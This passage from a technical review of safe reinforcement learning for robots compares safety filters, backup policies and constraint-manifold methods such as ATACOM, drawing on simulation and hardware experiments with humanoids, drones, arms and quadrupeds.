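Nearly all of the reduction is in torque violations. A torque limit needs no barrier function, since software can cap the command. For joint speed, which the barrier condition is meant to limit, one version had 24% fewer violations than the unfiltered policy and the other had 26% more. The runs were so short that these differences may be due to chance.

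In simulation the same filter eliminated every violation, so those on hardware come from the difference between the model and the robot. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the researchers could only partly correct it. The force estimate also lags when a foot hits the ground. In their analysis, if the error in acceleration never exceeds δ̄, a joint's speed can exceed its limit by up to about δ̄/λ. On hardware, the filter therefore guarantees only that the robot stays near the safe set, and a designer who needs strict compliance has to set the limits lower by that margin.

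The filter also doesn't prevent falls, because no constraint in it describes balance. In 200 simulated trials at high walking speed, every trial without the filter ended when the robot violated a joint or collision limit, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, the robot lasted about 3 seconds and then always fell. On simulated uneven ground, the quadratic program sometimes had no solution, and the software switched to damping the joints or using the policy's own command with capped torques.

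Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, studied a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 metres square without hitting an obstacle. The policy controlled only the steering. Steering does not immediately change the distance from the robot's centre to the obstacle, so using this distance as the barrier function has the same defect as h = d for the cart. They solved this by measuring from a point slightly ahead of the centre, because that point moves sideways as soon as the robot turns. Their filter could both steer and slow the robot, but heavily favoured steering.

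The filter switches on only when h has fallen to zero or below, about 5 centimetres before contact. It then relies on the barrier condition to push the robot back out, which is a weaker use of the theory than keeping h positive throughout. All training took place in simulation. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a four-wheeled robot with the filter switched off, to find out what the policies had learned. The physical runs closely matched the simulated ones, but they did not test the barrier.

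In some tasks the robot has to touch a person, and a barrier on distance would make the task impossible. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a UR3e arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm. Their barrier function limits the energy of the impact:

h = E_max − ½m‖v‖²

With a moving mass m of 0.93 kilograms and an energy budget E_max of 0.30 joules, the gripper may move at up to 0.80 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales the velocity down and keeps its direction.

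The researchers trained the policy in simulation with a reward that penalized contact forces above 50 newtons, their limit for safe contact. A version rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded that limit in 52% of simulated attempts, compared with 0.2% for the final version. The researchers then added the barrier and tested the finished system with 12 volunteers. Each volunteer did three handovers for every combination of five objects and two hand positions, for a total of 360. The contact force stayed below 10 newtons in every handover and below 7 newtons in 95% of them.

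The barrier alone does not guarantee those forces. If a hand absorbs 0.30 joules while yielding by 3 centimetres, the average force is 10 newtons, but if it yields by only 6 millimetres, the average is 50. The arm's motors can also keep pushing after the gripper has stopped, and kinetic energy does not account for that force. Mulkana and colleagues chose the budget by experiment. They report no handovers without the barrier for comparison, so the gentle policy may have contributed as much to the low forces as the filter did. Only half of the arm's 30 test reaches ended within a centimetre of the target, and some volunteers moved their hands to help.

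### How the filter changes learning

A filter can speed up learning, because the robot spends no time in states from which it could learn only that it has crashed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight, with a filter that plans a short safe trajectory at every step instead of using a barrier function. They also began each episode from a state that the filter could certify, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction:

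r − w·‖u_p − u‖²

In the main comparison, these drones reached 80% of their final performance seven times faster than the best drones trained without the filter, although each training step took about five times as long to compute. Unfiltered drones violated a constraint in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with 0.22% for filtered drones. The filtered rate is not zero because the filter's designers softened its constraints so that it would always find a solution. At 50 steps a second, that rate means about one violation every nine seconds. Most would exceed a limit on position, speed or tilt only slightly, but a robot that must never touch anything could not train with softened constraints.

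*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good the final policy can be, contrary to what researchers have long suspected. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest possible invariant set. Any learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, and the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates a constraint. In simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop allowed no violations in training, and the final policies matched or outperformed unfiltered ones.

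A barrier filter is usually more restrictive than the perfect filter in the theorem. In the cart example, accelerating at +1 for one fiftieth of a second would leave h at 0.39, so a perfect filter would allow it, while the barrier filter with α(h) = h brakes. If the task is to stop just short of the wall, this restriction slows the cart down. The filtered cart takes about 1.5 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the wall, compared with 1.0 for a cart that coasts and then brakes fully. It takes 3.8 seconds to get within 1 centimetre, while the other cart still takes only about 1.0. The policy can't learn the faster approach because the filter blocks it. A steeper α reduces the delay but also reduces the margin for error.

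The filter can also trap a robot. If the goal lies directly behind a round pillar, the permitted action closest to "drive forward" may be to slow down and stop, even though a detour would reach the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such unwanted resting points and the endless loops a filter can create. Exploration noise may free a learning robot from some of these traps, and a policy that trains with the filter can learn to start the detour earlier.

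A policy can also become dependent on the filter. Near the wall, the cart brakes at 1.42 metres per second squared whether the policy proposes +1 or +2, so both proposals earn the same reward and training does not favour the safer one. Guerrier and colleagues' robot learned to reach the goal while training with the filter, but without the filter it drove straight into the obstacle's area. The network's estimates of future reward were high even inside the obstacle, because the robot had never experienced a collision there.

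The drones tested by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues depended on their filter just as much. When the correction penalty was small (w = 0.1), the trained policy scored 212.6 out of 250 with the filter and 11.2 without it. At w = 10, it scored 210.7 either way, but without the filter its scores varied far more and it still violated constraints. The penalty also made the flight smoother, because a drone that keeps pushing against its limits jerks back and forth as the filter corrects it.

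More recent work often leaves the penalty out. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) and *FAITH* (2026), the policy adapts to the filter through ordinary rewards alone. This is reasonable if the filter will always be on, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues supports it for a perfect filter. The filter in *FAITH* is a neural network that only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the finished robot.

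Guerrier and colleagues tried to remove the policy's dependence on the filter by gradually fading the filter out during training. The policy learned to avoid the obstacle by itself and to drive out again after a collision. But it learned this by colliding, which is acceptable only in a simulator. A physical robot that must never collide has to keep its filter on during and after training, so its policy may never learn to avoid obstacles without it, leaving the robot at risk of a collision if the filter fails.

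## Keeping a safe way to stop: braking and backup policies

The barrier function above is based on a formula for the cart's stopping distance, but most robots have no such formula. A filter can instead simulate an emergency manoeuvre at every control step and permit an action only if the manoeuvre would still succeed afterwards.

### States that are already doomed

A robot can reach a state where it hasn't yet violated a constraint but can no longer avoid doing so, like the gripper that was moving down too fast for its motors to stop it. The boundary of these states is hard to work out. For an arm with seven joints, it depends on the positions and speeds of all seven at once, because the arm may be able to stop its hand quickly in one posture but not in another.

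The standard way to find every doomed state is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. A computer lays a grid over all possible states, marks the points that violate a constraint and works backward in time to find the points from which the robot can't avoid a violation. The remaining points form the largest possible invariant set. With 100 values for each number in the state, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 grid points. A drone with a ten-number state needs 10²⁰, which at one byte per point would fill 100 million one-terabyte disks. The seven-joint arm needs 10²⁸. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out that much of this work would be wasted, because a robot with a particular task doesn't need the answer for every state.

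### Checking for a way back

A small region around a resting point, such as a drone hovering in place, is much easier to certify. The dynamics there are almost linear, so engineers can use standard methods to prove that a simple controller keeps the robot nearby. This region is called the *base set*. A backup policy is a controller designed to bring the robot into the base set from further away. As long as it would succeed from the current state, the robot has a safe way to stop.

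Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, express this idea as a *backup barrier function*:

h(x) = min{ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h_S(x_b(t)), h_B(x_b(T)) }

Here x_b(t) is the state the robot would reach after t seconds under the backup policy. The function h_S measures the safety margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and h_B is positive inside the base set. The first term is the smallest margin along the simulated path, and the second shows whether the path ends in the base set after T seconds. For the cart, with full braking as the backup policy, the smallest margin is the distance left after an emergency stop, as in the cart's earlier formula.

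The states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set by construction. From any of them, the backup policy keeps the robot safe for T seconds and brings it into the base set, where the certified controller can hold it indefinitely. The filter doesn't need an explicit description of the invariant set because it only has to simulate one path from the robot's current state. This computation grows far more slowly with the number of state variables than a grid-based one does.

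Two common kinds of filter use this test. The simpler one simulates the proposed action and switches to the backup policy if no safe path remains. The other applies the barrier condition to h and looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. This also requires computing how a small change in the current state would shift each point on the simulated path, which gives one linear condition on the action for each point.

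The second approach avoids two problems of hand-written barrier functions. The backup policy's action always satisfies every condition, so the quadratic program always has a solution, even with limited motors. Acceleration also immediately affects the simulated path, so the designer doesn't need a special barrier for constraints on position.

A computer can check the path only at separate moments, and the robot might touch something in between. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by requiring a margin of

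ε = ½ · T_s · l_φ · l_s

where T_s is the time between checks, l_φ is the highest speed at which the state can change, and l_s is the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin, which limits how fast the margin can change as the state changes. If a robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and the filter checks its distance from a wall every 0.02 seconds, the robot is never more than 0.01 seconds from a checked moment. A margin of 2 centimetres is enough.

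The better the backup policy, the more freedom the robot has. If the policy can only brake, the filter forbids every state from which the robot could avoid a collision by swerving but not by braking. A bad backup policy therefore makes the robot overcautious, but not unsafe, as long as the simulation is accurate.

### Braking trajectories for robot arms

Braking is often the only backup policy that an arm bolted to a table needs. Kiemel's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, uses it for industrial arms and a humanoid.

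The policy chooses an action ten times a second. For each joint, it outputs a number u between −1 and 1, which the software converts into an acceleration:

a = a_min + ½(1 + u)(a_max − a_min)

The software recalculates a_min and a_max at every step so that the joint can stay within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), whatever the policy chooses. Converting the policy's choice into an acceleration within this range is enough to keep a joint from running into its end stop. In a test where a simulated arm had to move its joints as fast as possible, they averaged 91% of maximum speed, compared with 92% for an ideal movement, and no joint exceeded a limit. When Kiemel replaced the conversion with heavy penalties for violations, 53% of movements broke a position or speed limit.

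Collisions need a further check because they depend on all the joints together. Before the arm executes an action, a physics simulator simulates the next tenth of a second, followed by braking all the joints until the arm stops. If every part of the arm keeps a minimum distance from obstacles and from the rest of the robot throughout the simulation, the arm executes the action. Otherwise, it begins the braking movement that the simulator checked one step earlier.

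This is enough to rule out collisions in Kiemel's setting. The arm starts at rest without touching anything, so it starts with a safe way to stop. After an approved action it still has one, because the simulator has just checked it. After a rejected action, the arm follows the safe stop it already had. The arm therefore has a safe way to stop at every step, even if the policy is a network with random weights.

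The argument holds only if the simulator predicts the movement correctly and runs until the robot is safe. A robot that stands still is safe if it can't tip over and nothing else is moving. Kiemel therefore claims to strictly prevent only collisions with static obstacles and collisions between the robot's own parts, and only for robots on a stable base.

In simulation, Kiemel tested the method on one, two and three seven-joint KUKA iiwa arms, and on 17 joints of the humanoid ARMAR-6. The robots had to touch as many randomly placed targets as possible. When ARMAR-6 took random actions without the collision check, it collided in 75% of its eight-second episodes. With the check, it had no collisions in 900 episodes, or two hours of movement. The table compares ARMAR-6's results when it learned the task with and without the check.

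| Check in training | Check in testing | Targets per second | Episodes with a collision | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.32 | 64.8% | none |
| No | Yes | 1.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.01 | 0% | 9.1% |

Adding the check only after training reduced performance by a fifth. Training with the check recovered part of the loss, because the policy learned to propose fewer actions that the check would reject. When Kiemel also calculated the reward from the commanded positions instead of the slightly delayed actual ones, the robot reached 2.20 targets per second.

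The same check can enforce other limits. When Kiemel lowered the permitted torque of the simulated arms by 40%, a trained policy exceeded the new limit in 52% of episodes with one arm and 84% with two. Once the simulator also checked torques, there were no violations, but the pair of arms reached 27% fewer targets.

Collision avoidance depended on a safety margin of 1 centimetre, and some experiments used up most of it. In one, two parts of ARMAR-6 came within 2.1 millimetres of each other. The joints lag slightly behind their commands, and the check compared distances only 100 times a second. A physical robot with larger errors would need a larger margin.

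Kiemel also ran the method on a physical KUKA iiwa, with a policy trained in simulation. Kiemel turned a monitor in front of the arm so that it blocked the way to a target. The policy received no information about the change and still directed the arm toward the target, but the filter stopped the arm before it hit the monitor. For this to work, the simulator had to be given the monitor's new position. The check was fast enough for real hardware, taking at most about a fifth of the available time for one arm. The experiment didn't test learning on hardware, because the policy was already trained.

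Braking cannot prevent a flying ball from hitting the arm, so Kiemel trained a backup policy to dodge moving obstacles and simulated it for two seconds after each proposed action. When the arm moved at random next to a simulated person, the average time before a collision rose from 3.7 to 72 seconds. With balls thrown at the arm, it rose from 3.6 to 160 seconds. The method could not guarantee that the arm would avoid collisions, because the simulator could not predict where the person would reach next or where the next ball would come from. The simulations also took two to five times as long as the movements themselves, which is too slow for a physical robot.

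### Backup policies that learn

A robot can also learn a better backup policy without giving up the guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, published in its final form in 2025, introduces an algorithm for this called RLBUS. It starts with several hand-designed backup policies, each with its own base set, and adds a neural network as one more. At every control step, the filter simulates all of them and uses a smooth approximation of the largest barrier value:

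h(x) ≈ max( h₁(x), h₂(x), …, h_network(x) )

The robot is safe if at least one backup policy would succeed. Early in training, the network usually fails to reach a base set, so its barrier value is negative and the hand-designed policies determine where the robot may go. As the network improves, it succeeds from more states, and the permitted region grows. Once the simulated path enters a base set, the certified controller takes over from the network, so the network can't drive the robot out again.

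The backup policy's network learns from simulated backup paths, which the filter has to calculate anyway, so the robot never has to practise a failed recovery. Every point on a path earns a reward equal to the barrier value of the state where the path began, so the network learns to keep a larger margin and to reach the base set from further away. A second network learns the task, and its actions determine where the backup policy gets the most practice.

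The proof requires the robot to begin each episode in a state from which at least one of the current backup policies succeeds. RLBUS updates the network between episodes, when a simulated robot can start again somewhere safe. On a physical robot, an update could remove the recovery the robot was relying on, so the robot would have to return to a state that a hand-designed policy covers before the update.

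The only experiment used a simulated pendulum with two state variables. The highest reward was at an angle of 0.8 radians, which the two hand-designed backup policies did not cover. After 100 episodes, the learned policy had extended the permitted region to include that angle, and reward was higher than with the hand-designed policies alone. Neither version violated a constraint in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning did so repeatedly. The test was easy in one respect, because the motor could produce one and a half times gravity's maximum torque on the pendulum and so could hold it at any angle.

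In June 2026, Yun and colleagues extended the idea to larger systems with PS2-RL, a framework that trains the backup policy before the task policy.

In the first phase, the backup policy practises reaching the base set from many starting states. An attempt ends when it arrives or when it violates a constraint. If it arrives safely after N steps, it earns

βᴺ

where β is a number slightly below 1, and if it fails it earns nothing. With β = 0.99, for example, arriving after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and arriving after 100 is worth 0.37. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely first of all, and then to arrive quickly. Speed matters because the filter simulates only T seconds, so a slow recovery doesn't count.

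The many failures during this practice all happen in a computer model of the robot. On a single graphics processor, the first phase took 14 minutes for a simple vehicle and about 40 minutes for a drone.

In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed while the task policy learns, and a filter based on the backup barrier function corrects the task policy's actions. Yun and colleagues include the filter in the network they train, so the task policy learns how the filter will correct it. This phase took over four hours for the vehicle and almost 13 for the drone. Safety doesn't depend on training progress, because the filter corrects an untrained network's actions in the same way.

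The learned backup policy doesn't need a certificate. Certifying a neural network would require proving that it recovers from every state in some large region, and such proofs become intractable. The filter only simulates whether the network recovers from the states that the robot is about to enter, and it blocks the robot from entering those where the network would fail. Yun and colleagues had to certify only the base set and its simple controller. At worst, a useless backup policy would confine the robot to the base set.

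In the vehicle test, the target path swung 2.5 metres to either side, but the safety constraint kept the vehicle within 1.8 metres of the centre. The learned backup policy recovered from 33% of the tested states, compared with 23% for a hand-designed one, which reduced the average sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. With a longer simulation time, the learned policy covered 98% of the largest invariant set in the part that Yun and colleagues compared, so computing the set directly would have added almost nothing for this vehicle.

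The drone had ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. Its task was to fly a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, above the ceiling constraint of 3 metres. Near the ceiling, the learned backup policy recovered from 69% of the tested states and the hand-designed one from 36%. The position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. In each of the two tests, PS2-RL violated no constraint in 10,000 episodes.

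Results from other methods show how hard the tests were. Constrained policy optimization, a standard cost-budget method, kept the drone below the ceiling in only 70% of episodes. A policy trained with a heavy penalty for violations did so in 99.9%, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres, although it followed the loop less closely. But these figures exclude violations during training. With a method that switches fully to a backup policy, as Kiemel's does, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of episodes, so a design meant to be provably safe can still fail when a computer runs it in separate time steps.

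When Yun and colleagues trained the drone policy with the filter and then removed it, every episode violated the ceiling constraint. When they instead trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the drone stayed safe, but its tracking errors were more than 40% larger.

PS2-RL has not run on hardware. Its proof requires a model or simulator that predicts the robot's movement exactly, without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and physical tests to future work. Ten state variables are few for a robot. A seven-joint arm has 14, counting each joint's position and speed, and a humanoid has several times as many. In principle the second phase could take place on a physical robot, since the filter works from the first step, but any error in the model would make the real recovery differ from the simulated one.

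### Asking a simulator instead of solving equations

Many robots have a simulator but no equations that a filter could use directly. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) developed a filter that needs only a program for computing the next state from the current state and an action. Their *implicit safe set algorithm* is "model-free" in that it doesn't need access to the program's internals, but it still needs the program's predictions to be correct.

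The algorithm doesn't simulate a full recovery. It avoids doomed states with a formula for robots that move on a flat surface, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain in detail:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

The distance to an obstacle is d, the smallest permitted distance is d_min, and ḋ is the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The robot must keep φ at or below zero, so it has to stay further away when it approaches faster. The constants σ, n and k are positive, and the designer must choose them so that the robot can always brake hard enough.

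With n = 1, the rule for choosing them is simple:

k ≥ v_max / a_brake

The constant k must be at least the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed. For a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared, k is half a second. At top speed, the formula requires an extra metre, although the robot could stop in half a metre. Applying the rule requires only the robot's top speed and braking limit, but it can forbid many safe states.

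During training, the filter uses the simulator to predict where the proposed action would lead. If φ would be too high, the filter tries other actions in several random directions from the proposal, doubling its step size each time until it finds a safe one. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one to locate the boundary. It picks the boundary point closest to the proposal. If no direction leads to a safe action, the filter searches a grid of all possible actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe one. The design rule guarantees that one exists.

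In Safety Gym, an earlier collection of simulated test tasks, this filter allowed no violations during training. The robots earned about 95% as much reward as those trained with leading safe-learning methods that offer no such guarantee.

The 2022 proof assumes almost no time between control steps. Zhao and colleagues later extended it to longer steps, since a robot that reacts only every tenth of a second may be too late if the filter is designed for instant reactions. Both versions treat the robot and the obstacles as circles and assume that the robot is never in danger from two obstacles at once. That assumption would fail in a narrow corridor, where turning away from one wall can bring the robot closer to the other.

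### A recovery policy during real training

An earlier experiment at Google did use a recovery policy on a physical robot during learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram four-legged robot. A learned policy set the rhythm of the steps and, in some tasks, the position of the feet. A conventional controller turned its outputs into motor torques.

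A recovery controller took over from the learned policy to steady the robot whenever it entered a *trigger set* of states close to a fall. The robot was in this set if its body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, if it tilted forward, backward or sideways by more than about 15 degrees, or if it was moving or rolling sideways too fast. In simulation, the recovery controller gave back control only when an approximate model predicted that the learned policy would stay out of the trigger set for a while. The computer on the real robot was too slow for this prediction, so the recovery controller took over for one second at a time.

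The robot learned to walk with less energy and to walk with its feet close together, both from scratch on hardware. To learn to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, it started with a policy trained in simulation. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the number of falls.

| Task | Training on hardware | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 |
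| Walking with narrow steps | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 |

By the end, the robot used 34% less energy than with its normal gait and had narrowed its steps by 41%. In the walking task, the recovery controller was active for about 20% of the steps at first and almost none at the end, partly because the learner was penalized whenever the controller took over. In the balancing task, the controller's share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5% of the steps, so the learned policy was in control for about a third of the time at the end.

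The two tasks without falls add up to 74 minutes. Even a robot that falls once every 25 minutes on average has about a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the record doesn't show that falls had become very rare. In the balancing task, the robot fell about once every seven minutes. Simulations of a larger quadruped, the Laikago, ran for much longer, and the robot fell in every task for which Yang and colleagues report a rate: 2.5% of training episodes for narrow steps, 7.2% for balancing and 9.5% for a gait in which both legs on one side move together.

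The method can't guarantee safety because nobody proved that the recovery controller succeeds from every state at the edge of the trigger set, and the filter doesn't simulate a recovery before it permits an action. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovery sometimes fails. They chose the set's limits using a theory of balance, then adjusted them on the real robot while it moved at random. The fall counts don't include this tuning. Their mathematical analysis shows how errors in the model affect performance on the task, but it doesn't put a limit on the number of falls.

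The choice of recovery controller also shows how hard it is to move these methods to hardware. In simulation, Yang and colleagues used a neural network trained to recover from random pushes. On the real robot, a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better, possibly because it had fewer parameters that could be wrong.

The more recent method in *SafeExplorer* corrects the bias that a recovery policy's interventions cause in the learner's updates. Like the Google study, it aims to make falls rare and does not prove that they can't happen. Proving that a legged robot can't fall would require a reliable prediction of how its feet meet the ground during a recovery, and a base set the robot can reach before falling.

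## Building the constraint into the robot's choice of actions

A safety filter lets the policy propose any action and then corrects the unsafe ones. Another approach is to give the policy only safe actions to choose from, so that even a random choice keeps the robot within its limits. Kiemel's method did this for the limits of single joints by converting a number between −1 and 1 into a permitted acceleration. ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), which Liu and colleagues used for their air hockey arm, does it for many constraints at once, including those that prevent collisions.

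### Turning limits into a surface

ATACOM starts from constraints of the form k(s) ≤ 0. To each one it adds a *slack variable* μ, a number that can't be negative, and so turns the inequality into an equation:

k(s) + μ = 0

The slack μ is how much room the robot has left before it reaches a limit. At 30 centimetres from a limit, k is −0.3 and μ is 0.3. The solutions of the equation form a surface in a space that has one extra dimension for each constraint. This surface is called the *constraint manifold*. For a robot on a rail with one limit, it is a line in the plane of position and slack. Every point on the surface corresponds to a safe state, so a robot that moves only along it never violates a constraint.

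The slack follows a rule of its own:

μ̇ = α(μ)·u_μ

Here u_μ is a virtual action that exists only in the software, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The rate at which the slack can change falls as the slack shrinks. The slack can come close to zero but can't reach it in finite time, much as h decays in the barrier condition.

For a robot with the dynamics ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u_s, staying on the surface requires

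ψ + J·(u_s, u_μ) = 0

where ψ is the rate at which k would change if the action were zero, and J lists how strongly the real and virtual actions change k + μ. ATACOM solves this equation with a controller of three terms:

(u_s, u_μ) = −J†ψ − λJ†c + B·u

The first term compensates for drift, meaning any change in k that the robot's action did not cause. The second pulls the robot back to the surface if an error has pushed it off, where c = k + μ is the size of the error and λ is the strength of the pull. In both, J† (the pseudoinverse of J) gives the smallest action that produces the required change. In the last term, the columns of B are directions along the surface, and the policy's output u sets how far to move in each. The robot executes u_s, and the learner records u.

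### A point robot near a wall

Suppose a small robot on a flat floor controls its velocity directly and must not cross a line in front of a wall. Its distance from the line is d, so k = −d and μ = d. Liu and colleagues recommend an exponential α and used α(μ) = e^(4μ) − 1 in a test with moving obstacles.

Movement parallel to the wall does not affect the constraint, so the third term leaves it unchanged. An output u toward the wall becomes the speed

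v = u·α / √(1 + α²)

To see the effect of the drift term, suppose the wall is the side of a large vehicle approaching the robot at 0.5 metres per second. Then ψ = 0.5, and the first term makes the robot retreat at 0.5/(1 + α²).

| Distance to the line | Speed toward a fixed wall, for an output of 1 m/s | Retreat from a wall approaching at 0.5 m/s, for an output of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.99 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
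| 10 cm | 0.44 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.04 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

When the robot is half a metre from the wall, ATACOM hardly changes its behavior, and the wall's approach only reduces the slack. At 1 centimetre, the robot can only creep forward, and it backs away almost as fast as the wall advances. The same formula would make the robot needlessly follow a wall that is moving away, so Liu and colleagues set the drift to zero in that case.

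The second term is zero while the robot is on the safe side of the line, because the software then sets the slack to −k. If a sensor error has let the robot drift 2 centimetres over the line, c is 0.02, because the slack can't go below zero. With λ = 5 per second, the robot moves back at 10 centimetres per second and slows down as the error shrinks.

With ATACOM, an output of 0.5 always produces half the speed of an output of 1, so the learner can tell the two apart. The quadratic-program filter, by contrast, made the cart brake equally hard for different unsafe proposals. ATACOM's mapping also needs only matrix operations rather than a solver, although this saved just 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run. When Liu and colleagues trained a simulated drone with each method, ATACOM was safer and coped better with random disturbances. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting actions gradually near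 a boundary, whereas the filter intervenes only once a proposed action breaks the barrier condition.

The choice of α affects learning. In a simulated task with one fixed obstacle, no robot hit the obstacle during training, whichever α the researchers chose. With the most cautious choice, however, the robot moved too slowly to reach its target in time.

Standard numerical methods can reverse a direction in B between neighbouring states, so that the same output would move the robot left in one place and right a centimetre further on. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues keep the directions aligned with the robot's original actions. The policy's outputs still correspond to robot actions only through the mapping, so ATACOM has to stay active after training.

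### What the robot and its designer must supply

ATACOM needs a correct model of how the robot responds to its actions. It also needs the velocities of other moving objects, though not a model of them, because the velocities enter the drift term. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot among ten obstacles that moved at up to half the robot's top speed. With exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 episodes. With velocities estimated from noisy positions, it succeeded in 93%. When the software treated the obstacles as stationary, success fell to between 51% and 55%, depending on how they moved.

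Somebody also has to write the constraints in advance, as functions with a well-defined slope. Liu's slides on this work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, list the need to verify the constraints carefully for each task as a limitation. The functions can be complicated, though. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a neural network that estimates the distance to a person's body in any posture. They trained a policy in simulation and ran it, with ATACOM still active, on a physical TIAGo++ robot that carried a cup of water near someone reaching across a table. A guarantee based on such a network depends on the accuracy of its distance estimates.

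The robot must also have enough independent motors. Each constraint at its limit removes one direction of movement, so a seven-joint arm can respect at most seven at once, and only if they restrict different movements. In the obstacle test, the robot still had collisions even with exact obstacle velocities when ten obstacles moved as fast as it did, because several could approach at once and leave it no safe action. Its success rate was 90% when the obstacles circled and 98% when they moved at random.

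Motor limits cause a related problem. If a robot controls its acceleration, a constraint on position alone doesn't work, for the same reason that h = d failed for the cart. Liu and colleagues replace it with a constraint that includes speed:

ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. For the cart with ζ(k) = 2k, this means v ≤ 2d, so the cart may approach at 1.5 metres per second until it is 75 centimetres from the wall. From there it would have to brake at 3 metres per second squared to keep satisfying the constraint, but its brakes deliver only 2. The proof assumes that a suitable action exists within the motors' limits, and Liu and colleagues call the design of constraints that ensure this an open problem.

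### What the proof covers when the model is wrong

If the model is perfect and all these conditions hold, a robot that starts on the surface stays on it. The proof also covers a policy that draws random actions, provided each action lasts for some minimum time. A robot that starts slightly off the surface returns to it, except from certain points where the pull vanishes. For example, a robot exactly at the centre of a round forbidden zone has no single nearest way out.

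Real models have errors, so Liu and colleagues add a disturbance to the dynamics and assume that it never exceeds some size ω. The robot then still approaches the surface, but it may stay off it by up to

J_max·ω / λ

where J_max is the steepest rate at which the constraints change with the state. Violations are therefore bounded but not absent. For the point robot J_max is 1. If its actual velocity differs from the model's by up to 5 centimetres per second and λ is 10 per second, it can cross the line by up to 5 millimetres.

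A 1-centimetre margin between the line and the wall would keep such a violation from becoming a collision. But the designer has to know ω to choose the margin, and the bound holds only while a suitable action exists.

In simulated air hockey, Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM with wrong values for the arm's top speed, from 50% to 150% of the true one. When the value was too high, ATACOM sent commands the arm was too slow to follow, and violations increased. When it was too low, the arm generally violated fewer constraints but hit the puck more slowly. Even with the correct value, the arm violated at least one constraint in 0.1% of episodes, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the joints did not follow their commands exactly.

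### Learning air hockey on a physical arm

The real air hockey experiment is one of the few in which a policy improved on hardware while using this kind of safety method. Training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours on the physical table, so the KUKA arm started with the policy trained in simulation. A second arm, a Mitsubishi PA10 with a vacuum gripper, returned the puck after each shot. The 3,000 training episodes took about 24 hours.

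Alongside the policy, the algorithm uses a second network, the *value function*, to estimate future reward. After training in simulation, its estimates were badly wrong on the real table, and policy updates based on them would have quickly ruined the policy. The researchers therefore collected 100 episodes with the policy unchanged and used them to retrain only the value function. After that, both networks learned, but only between episodes, because the computer had to keep up with the arm during play. To smooth the motion, the software gave each new action a weight of 30% and the previous one 70%.

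The researchers evaluated the policy on 100 shots every 500 episodes. After the first 500 episodes, it was worse than at the start because the value function had not yet adapted to the real table. Then it improved steadily.

| Controller | Shots that scored | Puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from simulation, in simulation | 86% or 87% | 0.92 m/s |
| Same policy on the real table | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
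| Policy after 3,000 real episodes | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Conventional planning program on the real table | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

The first success rate is 86% in Liu's slides and 87% in the paper. With 100 shots per evaluation, the 71% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is small compared with the improvement. The planning program shot harder, but it did not correct for the uneven air flow, as the trained policy had learned to do. The air flow pushes the puck off course more on the right side of the table.

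Liu and colleagues report safety less completely than performance. They describe their method as the first to improve a real robot's performance while ensuring safety at every time step. As evidence, they report the largest violation during the evaluations, which they describe as "close to zero". They don't report how many violations, collisions or protective stops occurred in the 3,000 training episodes, when the arm was exploring and its policy was changing.

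The arm completed a day of fast movement close to a table, so no accident can have been severe enough to end the experiment. Smaller accidents are harder to rule out. Even if 600 evaluation shots produced no collisions, the true rate could still be 1 in 200, or about 15 collisions in 3,000 training episodes. At the simulated rate of 0.1%, about three training episodes would have included a violation. Two thirds of the constraints were joint limits, so most violations might not have involved any contact.

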